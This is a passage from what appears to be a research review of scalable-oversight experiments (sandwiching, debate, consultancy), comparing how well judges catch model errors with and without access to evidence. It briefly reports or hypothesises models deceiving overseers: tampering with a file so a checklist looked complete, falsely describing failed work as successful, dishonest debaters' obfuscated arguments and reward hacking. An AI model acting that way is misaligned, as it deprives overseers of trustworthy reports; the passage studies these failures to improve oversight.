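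The theorem also applies to a policy that already maximizes apparent return. Real training stops well before that, and it can reinforce a trick only if the agent tries it. Evidence on whether training reinforces such tricks in practice is still limited. The robot hand is a real case with human evaluators, though a simple one. Lang and Forré cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which a language model altered a file so that a checklist looked complete, but the evaluator was simulated. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, but their reward models were never given the stories the answers were about.

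Lang and colleagues also assume that what the evaluator observes depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent does, a simplification that matters more for language models. It excludes cases like an AI that manages someone's money and falsely tells them that their investments are growing. But the evaluator in the bridge example is in much the same position as that client, because they have only the model's account of the inspection report.

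The theorem could cover this case if the state included the model's account. The evaluator's beliefs would then have to include how much to trust each sentence the model might write. An agent that hides an error message leaves a blank log, which an evaluator can learn to distrust, but a model that writes its own account can describe a failed installation as a success in as much detail as the evaluator wants.

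## Sandwiching experiments with and without a text to check

An evaluator who has only a model's own account can still question the model about it. Sandwiching experiments measure how much this questioning helps non-experts when the model knows more than they do but is often wrong. In the best-known experiment, people had a text to check for one task and no source for the other. They gained more from the model on the task with the text, but the experiment can't show that sharing the model's input makes oversight easier.

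### Cotra's proposal

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) described a gap between what a model can do and what people can get it to do. GPT-3 had learned from a lot of medical text and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt the way a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than the model could get its best advice and know when they had it.

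Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to study this. Experts first train a model on the task, which sets the standard that the non-experts must match. In Cotra's examples, people who can't code train a model to write short programs, and people who speak only English, with at most a dictionary to help them, train one to translate into French. Cotra guessed that the non-experts would need models that explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, and ways to split a hard problem among many people.

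In the comments under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one reader suggested that an easy way to produce non-experts would be to give people who could do the task too little time, or to keep some relevant facts from them. Limiting their time would create an effort gap, and withholding facts would create an information gap.

A more sceptical reader compared the problem to drafting a contract. The business owner knows what the deal is for and the lawyer knows the law. Yet even after centuries of practice, the reader argued, the two usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contracts would. If that is right, there may be no general procedure for making such a pair do as well as one person with both kinds of knowledge.

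### An assistant and two kinds of question

Bowman and colleagues ran the first simple trial of sandwiching. Their assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to be helpful. Five people worked on each of two tasks and could chat with the assistant however they liked. They could also reset the conversation so that the assistant answered again without its earlier replies in its context. For each question, they chose one of four answers, stated their confidence, and then saw the correct answer.

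One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects such as law and sociology. Participants had no time limit, but they had no source text and couldn't search the web. The other task used QuALITY, which asks questions about a long passage, in this case a story. The whole story appeared in the chat, where both the assistant and the participant could consult it, but the participant had only five minutes. The instructions were to skim or spot-check the story rather than read it from start to finish.

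Everyone answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU, no source | QuALITY, story available |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Gain over people alone, percentage points | 18.2 | 28.2 |
| Group vote, people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Group vote, people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
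| Experts or untimed readers, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The group vote combines four people's answers and gives more weight to confident ones. The best method for the assistant alone was to generate 20 lines of reasoning and keep the one its reward model scored highest. When simply asked for an answer, the assistant got 57.2% on MMLU and 59.2% on QuALITY.

The assistant made people much more confident, and they were not always right to be. The group gave its maximum confidence to 84 of the MMLU answers and 89 of the QuALITY answers, and these were right 81% and 88% of the time. With so few questions, chance could easily produce that difference. The share of all the group's errors that carried maximum confidence is more worrying:

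```
MMLU:     84 × 0.19 ≈ 16 of the 22 wrong answers
QuALITY:  89 × 0.12 ≈ 11 of the 14 wrong answers
```

Someone who rechecked only the doubtful answers would have missed about three-quarters of the errors on either task.

### How people checked the answers

On QuALITY, one participant's most reliable strategy was to ask a question and then ask for a quotation from the passage that contained the answer. The participant could then quickly search the story to check whether the quotation was real. When the assistant paraphrased, its answers often included an unusual term such as "radium gun" or "Jupiter", which people could search for to find the right scene. People built confirmed details into their next question, for example by asking why Maitland was not at the party instead of whether he was. This worked less well for interpretive questions, such as what a story's message was, where the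 assistant tended to invent things or rely on weak hints.

An assistant's quotation can be only loosely connected to its claim. In one published conversation, a participant asked what harm had come of a space patrol captain's night in a pleasure palace and requested an excerpt. The assistant answered that a pirate had escaped, but quoted a passage about the captain brooding over a woman's letter while a dancer performed. The participant then asked about details from the other options, such as whether anyone had mugged the captain, and chose the right answer. The conversation doesn't show whether they ever looked at the story. Bowman and colleagues drew their account of these strategies from transcripts and participants' notes, so it is unclear how often people checked the text rather than taking the assistant's word.

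On MMLU there was no text to search, so people tested the assistant for consistency. They asked for facts and definitions before revealing the question, or reset the conversation and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question. They averaged two resets per question, compared with 0.1 on QuALITY. They learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

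Consistency is a weak test of an assistant's answers, as the paper's example of a participant accepting a false claim shows. The participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The assistant confidently rejected two of the styles when asked about them in separate conversations. It ranked authoritarian leadership in the middle for productivity in one reply and called it the least effective in the other. The participant still ruled out authoritarian leadership and chose democratic leadership. A copy of the 1939 study would have shown which style was the most productive.

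### Whether the text caused the larger gain

With the assistant, people gained 28 points on QuALITY, where they had a text to check, and 18 on the task without one. But on QuALITY they had the story and the same five-minute limit both with and without the assistant. No group had the assistant without the story, so the 28 points measure what an assistant adds for people who already have the evidence.

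Most of the difference between the two gains comes from the starting scores. People started lower on QuALITY largely because of the time limit, since careful readers with no limit score over 90%. People improved on the assistant's best score by 9.8 points on MMLU and 9.9 on QuALITY. This comparison is arguably more relevant to overseeing a model because it shows what the people contributed, and by this measure the text made almost no difference.

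Different people did the two tasks, and the researchers analysed only four of the five on each. They excluded one person per task who had done far better than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and had beaten the assistant's best score. There was a reason to exclude them, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but doing so also lowered the starting scores. If those two had scored the same with the assistant as without it, including them would have cut the gains to about 15 points on MMLU and 23 on QuALITY.

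Having a text looks more useful when people vote as a group. Voting raised the score of people with the assistant by 9.2 points on QuALITY but only 2.6 on MMLU. A vote helps most when people make different mistakes. Readers with five minutes may have checked different parts of a story, while people without a source may have received the same wrong fact from the same assistant. That would be an advantage of having a text, but four voters per task are too few to establish it.

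### More conversation, lower accuracy

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained the data from this experiment and a replication, and checked whether longer conversations led to better answers. The table shows the average number of messages people sent per question.

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
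| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On MMLU, people who talked longer or reset the conversation were significantly more likely to be wrong. On QuALITY, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people on MMLU answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the assistant. A rough calculation shows that this could produce the whole gain. Correcting the unaided score for lucky guesses among four options gives the share of answers people knew. Suppose they accepted the assistant's direct answer to everything else:

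```
share known     = (0.572 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75   ≈ 0.43
expected score  = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572     ≈ 0.76
```

The actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the assistant was as accurate on the questions people didn't know as on the rest, and it was probably less accurate on those. Still, people could have beaten both the assistant and their own unaided score without catching any of the assistant's errors by questioning it. Such a gain would shrink as models come to know nearly everything their evaluators know.

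The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, somewhat below the actual 76.8%. This makes it slightly more plausible that people caught errors by checking the story, though a gap of five points on 100 questions is weak evidence. The link between long conversations and wrong answers on MMLU could also arise because people talk longer about harder questions.

### Two larger experiments

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two options, and participants knew the model was usually but not always right. A participant who accepted all of its direct answers would score 75%.

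In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5 and had no other source. They were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%. The model's direct answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and participants got 72 of those 192 questions right. The other 120 give a false positive rate of about 62%, counting the undecided as having accepted the error, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

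Even those 72 successes overstate how well questioning worked, because in 20 of them the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. Participants drew out a contradiction or pieced together useful information in 40 of the 72, about a fifth of the cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. These successes depend on the model contradicting itself, which a model with a consistent false belief wouldn't do.

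Half the participants first read an argument for each option. They were 73% accurate overall and the rest were 69% accurate, which was not a significant difference. They did significantly better on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

The second experiment gave people access to evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They stated their confidence, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, stated their confidence again, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final verdict. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

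| Group | People | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 53, by design | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research questions | 53, by design | 73% |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% |

No group scored above 75%, which a person could get without checking anything. The research questions didn't help, perhaps because too few of them were useful. Experts thought only about 40% were likely to help a non-expert. The ten people without AI help did as well as the rest on average, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. But that group was small, and the researchers recruited it separately, so its results can't show that people do better without the model's answer.

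Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of recruits, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, a wrong answer about the law of evidence might define hearsay correctly and cite a real rule, but misapply it. Someone who looks up the definition and the rule will find that both are correct, and may take this as evidence for the conclusion.

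A perfect reasoner would sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, because some of the evidence they found would be misleading. Over many wrong answers, though, their confidence should fall on average. People's confidence in wrong answers rose on average, so even with access to the web, they were misreading the evidence or giving it the wrong weight. Confirmation bias would explain this, and so would a lack of expertise, since non-experts may not see why a rule doesn't apply.

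### Sandwiching in 2026

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied the sandwich design to software. Someone who wants a website but can't program makes a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and a model has to write the full requirements. The system breaks the job into small decisions and asks the user to select or rank options. The user can also say they don't care or don't know. Each reply shapes the later questions.

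The score is the share of the user's intended requirements that the final document meets, averaged over 37 cases.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares the last two figures for Gemini. The improvement over asking nothing is smaller, at 19%, because ordinary conversation made Gemini's documents worse than asking nothing did.

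The users in these tests were simulated by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and an AI judge scored the documents. The researchers also hired one non-expert for ten cases, and the scores again rose as the person answered more questions. That is encouraging, but a test with one person is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

The information gap is reversed here, as it is between the business owner and the lawyer, because the user knows what they want and the model has to find out. Small, concrete questions seem a good way for the model to learn this, but they wouldn't help the user notice a false statement about something only the model has seen. Another 2026 paper in the sandwiching tradition, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, has models argue in front of a weaker judge.

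### Isolating access to the evidence

The QuALITY results fill only half of the table that a test of shared evidence would need:

| | People alone | People with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Story available | 48.6% | 76.8% |
| Story withheld from people | Not tested | Not tested |

In the missing cell on the right, the assistant would keep the story and people would have only the chat. If they accepted all its answers, they would score about 59 to 67%, and access to the story would account for 10 to 18 points. If skilful questioning got them to 75%, access to the story would make almost no difference. The missing cell on the left would measure how many answers people can guess from the question alone.

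Some studies come close to this comparison. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people looked for errors in a model's answers about documents. People given retrieved passages did about as well as those given the full document, and were faster. People given only another model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on the explanation too much and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this overreliance worse.

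*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested how people rate the accuracy of claims about data that record a series of events. People who saw citations to the steps and results of the analysis rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. Showing only the code didn't lower ratings of incorrect claims as much.

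In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI checker's evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be chance. But the raters could search the web in both conditions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to evidence either.

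A more direct test could use QuALITY again:

1. A model with the full story answers each question and argues for its answer. The researchers select equal numbers of right and wrong answers and show the same ones to every group.
2. Participants first say whether they already know the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used this step to separate people's own knowledge from their trust in the model, and it also fixed the model's accuracy in advance.
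3. For each question, chance decides whether the participant gets no story, the story for five minutes, the story with no time limit, or only the passages needed to settle the question, also for five minutes.
4. Participants accept or reject the model's answer. The software records which parts of the story they open and search for, and the correct answers stay hidden until the end.

Comparing people who don't have the story with people who have five minutes with it would show how much access helps under time pressure. Removing the time limit would show how much of the remaining problem is an effort gap, and supplying only the relevant passages would show how much comes from searching for them. Errors that people still accept with those passages would point to a skill gap or inattention. Repeating the test on exam questions, with textbook pages in place of the story, would show whether evidence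 helps as much when people lack background knowledge.

Using fixed answers gives up the conversation, which was the point of the original experiment. But in a live chat, people with the story would ask different questions from people without it, and so get different answers. A live chat could follow as a second stage, after the first stage shows how the story affects people's judgments of identical answers.

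The experiment would mainly measure the false positive rate and the share of correct answers people reject. It would need about 170 independent judgments of wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 60% to 45%, and more if each person judged several. The researchers would also have to screen out exceptionally fast readers before the test, using separate questions, so that nobody's test results affected whether they stayed in the analysis.

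## Debate when the judge cannot see the evidence

Everyone in the sandwiching experiment on QuALITY could consult the story, but debate experiments often withhold it from the judge. Two people or models who have the story argue for different answers, and the judge decides between them using only their arguments and the passages they quote.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one person or model argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. In most of these experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted the consultant would score 50%. Someone who always trusted an ordinary assistant would be right as often as the assistant was. Consultancy scores therefore measure how well judges resist one-sided arguments and don't show how well people do with a typical model.

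### A picture that only the debaters see

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave more true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

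Language models of the time were poor at conversation, so the researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two players see the whole image. One claims the correct digit, the other claims a wrong one, and they take turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke. The judge is an image classifier that sees only the four or six pixels they reveal. A player can choose misleading pixels but can't alter them. The table shows how often the judge was right.

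| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can switch to another digit | Debate, liar must keep to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For the last column, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any of the lies worked. Making the liar commit to one claim accounts for much of the gain. If the digit is a 3 and the liar has to defend a 7, the honest player can look for pixels that no 7 would contain.

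Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels with ink, so an honest player could not show that a spot where an 8 would have a stroke was blank. The players were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The results therefore show what very strong players can achieve, but they don't show whether training would produce such players.

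Irving and colleagues also describe a version of debate for people, in which two players describe a photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal only one pixel during the game. Suppose one says that a spot is the cat's green eye. If the spot isn't green, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who keeps it hidden is in effect accepting the claim. The judge can therefore rely on many statements that nobody has proved. Honest players usually won, but the trial was informal.

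The threat works only if there is something to reveal. If two players argue about whether a coin landed on heads and nobody can show the judge the coin, the judge learns nothing useful from the argument.

### Human debaters and certified quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people in every role. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. In each debate, two people who had read a science-fiction story from QuALITY defended different answers to a hard question about it before a judge who hadn't read it.

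Debaters could support their arguments with certified quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they came word for word from the story. These do the same job as the pixels in the image game. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per round, and an average story had about 27,700:

```
2 × 250 ÷ 27,700 ≈ 1.8% of the story per round
```

By the end, judges had seen an average of 3.5% of the story.

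After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. One who reached 90% for the right answer after two extra rounds would score about −0.25, and one who gave the right answer only 5% would score about −4.3 before any deduction for extra rounds. This scoring rewards judges for reporting their doubts honestly and for not prolonging the debate to see the whole story.

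| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge correct | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

On average, consultancy judges scored worse than they would have by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. Consultants who defended the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, which is the false positive rate for consultancy.

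The consultants revealed more of the story than the debaters did, but in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong (about 13 of about 25), the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has the same story and a reason to quote whatever the other side leaves out. If a debater quoted the bridge report's reassuring readings from March to December, the opponent could quote the next sentence, about January.

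Debate still failed when the honest side argued badly. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence from the story. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

The difference between 84% and 74% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through and the mix of participants changed over the months. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less new material than people did and was bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for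 the right one (74%).

### Debates between language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with AI debaters. They also withheld QuALITY stories from the judge, and software checked quotations against the text. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds and were limited to 900 words in total.

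| What the judge had | Model judge (GPT-4-Turbo) | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | At least 89%, from earlier data |

In this experiment, people who had only the question scored 60%. A score for people in that position is one of the figures missing from the sandwiching experiment. The two scores would not be directly comparable, because the sandwiching experiment gave people four options and this one gave them two.

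The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the lost accuracy debate restores:

```
model judge:   (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) ≈ 63%
human judges:  (88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60)   ≈ 97%
```

The human figure is probably too high, because Khan and colleagues expected careful readers to score above 89% on the questions they selected. But it suggests that people can do nearly as well with a few hundred words of argument and quotation as with a whole story.

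More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This matters for training because developers who don't know the right answer can still reward a model for persuading the judge. In these experiments, that reward would help if the model had an opponent and do harm if it didn't.

Human judges failed for much the same reasons as in the study by Michael and colleagues. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they couldn't get the key evidence from the consultant. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the honest side had chosen poor quotations, and in 26%, no quotation could easily show the right answer.

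The results depend on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

### Earlier debates in which the judge had the story

Two earlier experiments on QuALITY found no benefit from debate, but their judges could look at the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question and to pick one to three short passages as evidence. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the chosen passages, and some saw all three: the story, the passages and the arguments.

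Judges who saw the passages without arguments did best, and those who saw only the story did worst. So pointing judges to evidence helped them, but adding arguments about it had no measurable benefit.

The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per judgment. The table shows the results when judges had little reason to abstain.

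| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Passages, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The arguments made judges slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A debater can draw a wrong inference from a genuine quotation, as one question from the follow-up shows. The wrong answer was that an alien ship wanted to deliver its passengers to bounty hunters. The honest writer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no quotation can prove. The other writer quoted a line in which the ship's machine refers to its "masters" and argued that these were probably bounty hunters. If the judge couldn't see the story, the honest side could challenge the opponent to quote any mention of bounty hunters, and the lack of a reply would be some evidence that there was none.

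*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three reasons that Michael and colleagues gave for their better results: their debates were longer, their judges couldn't read the story, and their judges could ask questions. Later results make the hidden story the most likely explanation, because Khan and colleagues found that questions from the judge made no difference to the accuracy of debate and that model judges did best after one or two rounds.

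This fits the distinction between an effort gap and an information gap. A judge who has 90 seconds with the whole story can search it for a disputed phrase, so the debaters' quotations add less than they would for a judge who can see only those quotations.

### The same procedures with shared and withheld evidence

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate on nine tasks, some with an information gap and some without, using 128 questions per task. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and was also one of the four models that acted as judges.

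On three tasks, the debaters had an article and the judge saw only their arguments and verified quotations. On the other six, the judge had the same input as the debaters. Five of those tasks used text questions on subjects such as mathematics and logic, and one used exam questions with images. The table compares debate with the judge answering without help.

| Task | What the judge could see | Debate compared with answering directly |
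|---|---|---|
| Three reading tasks | Not the article | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest |
| Five text tasks | The same question as the debaters | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| One image task | The same image and question | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On the reading tasks, all four judges did best when they just read the article and answered the question. This is strong evidence that developers who can share a document with the evaluator should do so rather than have models argue about it. The finding applies to articles short enough for a model to read in full, but may not apply to a person with ten minutes to read a 140-page report.

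The image result is weaker evidence than the others. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model in the study that could process images, so it judged debates between copies of itself. The judge therefore had the same information and skill as the debaters. The questions came from MMMU, on which other models did nearly as well without the images, so many of the answers may not have depended on them.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the consultant defended the answer it believed, which is closer to ordinary use. On the reading tasks, the consultant chose the right answer 88% of the time, and judges who trusted it did well overall, but they also tended to believe it when it was wrong. When an opponent argued against the model's chosen answer, judges caught many more of its errors but accepted fewer of its right answers. On the reading tasks, overall accuracy was higher without the opponent.

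### A judge that reads descriptions of an image

In the image game, the judge saw a few real pixels. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), the judge saw none, because it was a language model that can't process images. Two vision-language models saw an image and a question, and each wrote a detailed description of the image. If they disagreed about the answer, they debated for two rounds, each defending its own answer. The judge read the descriptions and arguments and chose an answer.

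The researchers used four debaters with about 7 billion parameters each and three collections of questions about images. The table covers only questions on which two of the models disagreed. The first column of figures shows how often each model was right by itself, and the next two show how often the judge was right after hearing from it. The last column gives the improvement from debate in percentage points.

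| Model | Alone | After consultancy | After debate | Improvement from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 28.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 5.5 |

Much of the improvement of almost 29 points for Molmo-O comes from its opponent. If two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so a judge could improve on Molmo-O just by siding with its opponent more often. The 5.5-point improvement for Qwen2.5-VL, the best debater, is a better guide to what the debate added.

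The judge also may not have been the weaker party. It had 32 billion parameters and special training in reasoning, and many of the questions involved mathematics or college-level subjects. Such a judge might correct a debater's reasoning without knowing anything reliable about the image. Two further comparisons would help, one with the judge answering from the question alone and one with an equally capable judge that could see the image.

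Still, when Adhikari and Lapata trained LLaVA-1.5 on the judge's written reasoning from debates, its average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training it instead on the judge's reasoning from consultancies lowered its accuracy to 43.4%.

### Why a description is weaker than a quotation

The software can detect an invented quotation by comparing characters, but it cannot check a description of an image this way because the description is in the model's own words. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model could lead the judge to a wrong conclusion with a hallucinated description.

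In the market photograph, a model mistook a canvas bag for a dog. In a debate about that photograph, one debater might describe a brown dog asleep under the table and the other a brown bag. The researchers instructed the judge to check whether each debater's arguments fit that debater's own description, but both debaters could pass this check. The judge might then prefer the dog because its description is more detailed.

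If both debaters mistakenly see a dog, the judge has even less information to judge by. Different models can make the same mistake, as when three models identified Sprite Zero as Pepsi. An opponent helps only if it notices the error. In this setup, the two models wouldn't debate the question if the shared mistake led them to the same answer.

For a judge that can process images, the closest equivalent of a certified quotation is a crop of the image. Software can crop the area under the table and confirm that the crop matches the original, so the judge could see the bag. Like a quotation, a crop can mislead by leaving something out, but the opponent could respond with a larger crop.

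### Can a hidden document stand in for a skill gap?

Researchers withhold documents from the judge partly to study models that know or understand more than their supervisors. Few models could think better than people in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested using models that knew more than the judge as a substitute.

Hiding a document from the judge is practical for research because the right answers are known and researchers control exactly what the judge lacks. When the document is fiction, judges also have almost nothing to go on except the debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The setup also directly matches some real cases, such as an evaluator who can't see the bridge report or a company's private records.

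However, hiding the story doesn't reduce the judge's ability to understand it. In the product from the first section, the judge's chance of having the evidence starts at zero, and a quotation supplies that evidence. The chance of recognising the error is already high, because most adults can understand a line from a short story once they see it. A quotation can't make up for a lack of skill in the same way. An untrained judge would learn very little from an accurate quotation from the table of displacement readings.

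*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the gains in hidden-story experiments come from finding evidence rather than better checking. In support of this, Kenton and colleagues found that most of the benefit disappeared when the judge and the debaters had the same input. But those tasks also differed in subject and difficulty, and some of the judges were as capable as the debaters or too weak to follow them.

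Debate could in principle help with a skill gap by breaking a problem into steps that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one model gives a count of 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all. But the model has to give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. The opponent picks that half, the model divides it again, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

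Nothing was hidden in this example. The debate helps because it leads to one step that the judge can check, and the opponent can always find the half with the error. Some arguments can't be split this way. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and complicated that the honest side can't give a short rebuttal. A hidden-story experiment is unlikely to reveal this problem, because the honest side can often settle the question with one good quotation.

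Experiments that hide a document from the judge are therefore good evidence about information gaps but much weaker evidence about skill gaps. Experiments in which the judge sees everything are more informative about skill gaps, and several appeared in 2026.

### Debates with nothing hidden

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the problem and a stronger model's answer. In debate, it also saw arguments from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

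The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, it cut the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points without making the judge reject noticeably more right answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs, the idea that a critic helps under these two conditions is still a hypothesis.

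A good objection might give an input on which the program fails. A judge that couldn't find such an input itself may still be able to work out what the program does with it. Pointing helped people find errors in long documents in a similar way, but here the critic has to discover the evidence rather than locate it in a text. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement.

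Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on real but unfamiliar subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Across five experiments, 507 people each judged a single claim. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides from its own knowledge. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject.

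Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the right statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. In consultancy, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate helped, but judges who read one were still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment differs from the QuALITY debates in too many ways for a direct comparison, but it suggests that high scores are harder to reach when people start with mistaken beliefs and there is no story that settles the question.

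The researchers also asked some people about a related claim instead of the one debated. The share of correct answers rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to raise their accuracy than to lower it.

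### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments prompted models to debate but didn't train them to, whereas the 2018 proposal was about training. A model trained to win debates might learn to inform the judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes an experiment in which models trained by debating copies of themselves about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. The models had to defend the right answer exactly half the time. The training made judges more accurate.

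In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems that the judge could see. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses an AI model's judgments in place of a person's. Reward hacking means exploiting errors in those judgments to get a higher reward without doing the task better.

In the debate version, one model plays two roles:

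1. As the solver, it writes a solution to a problem.
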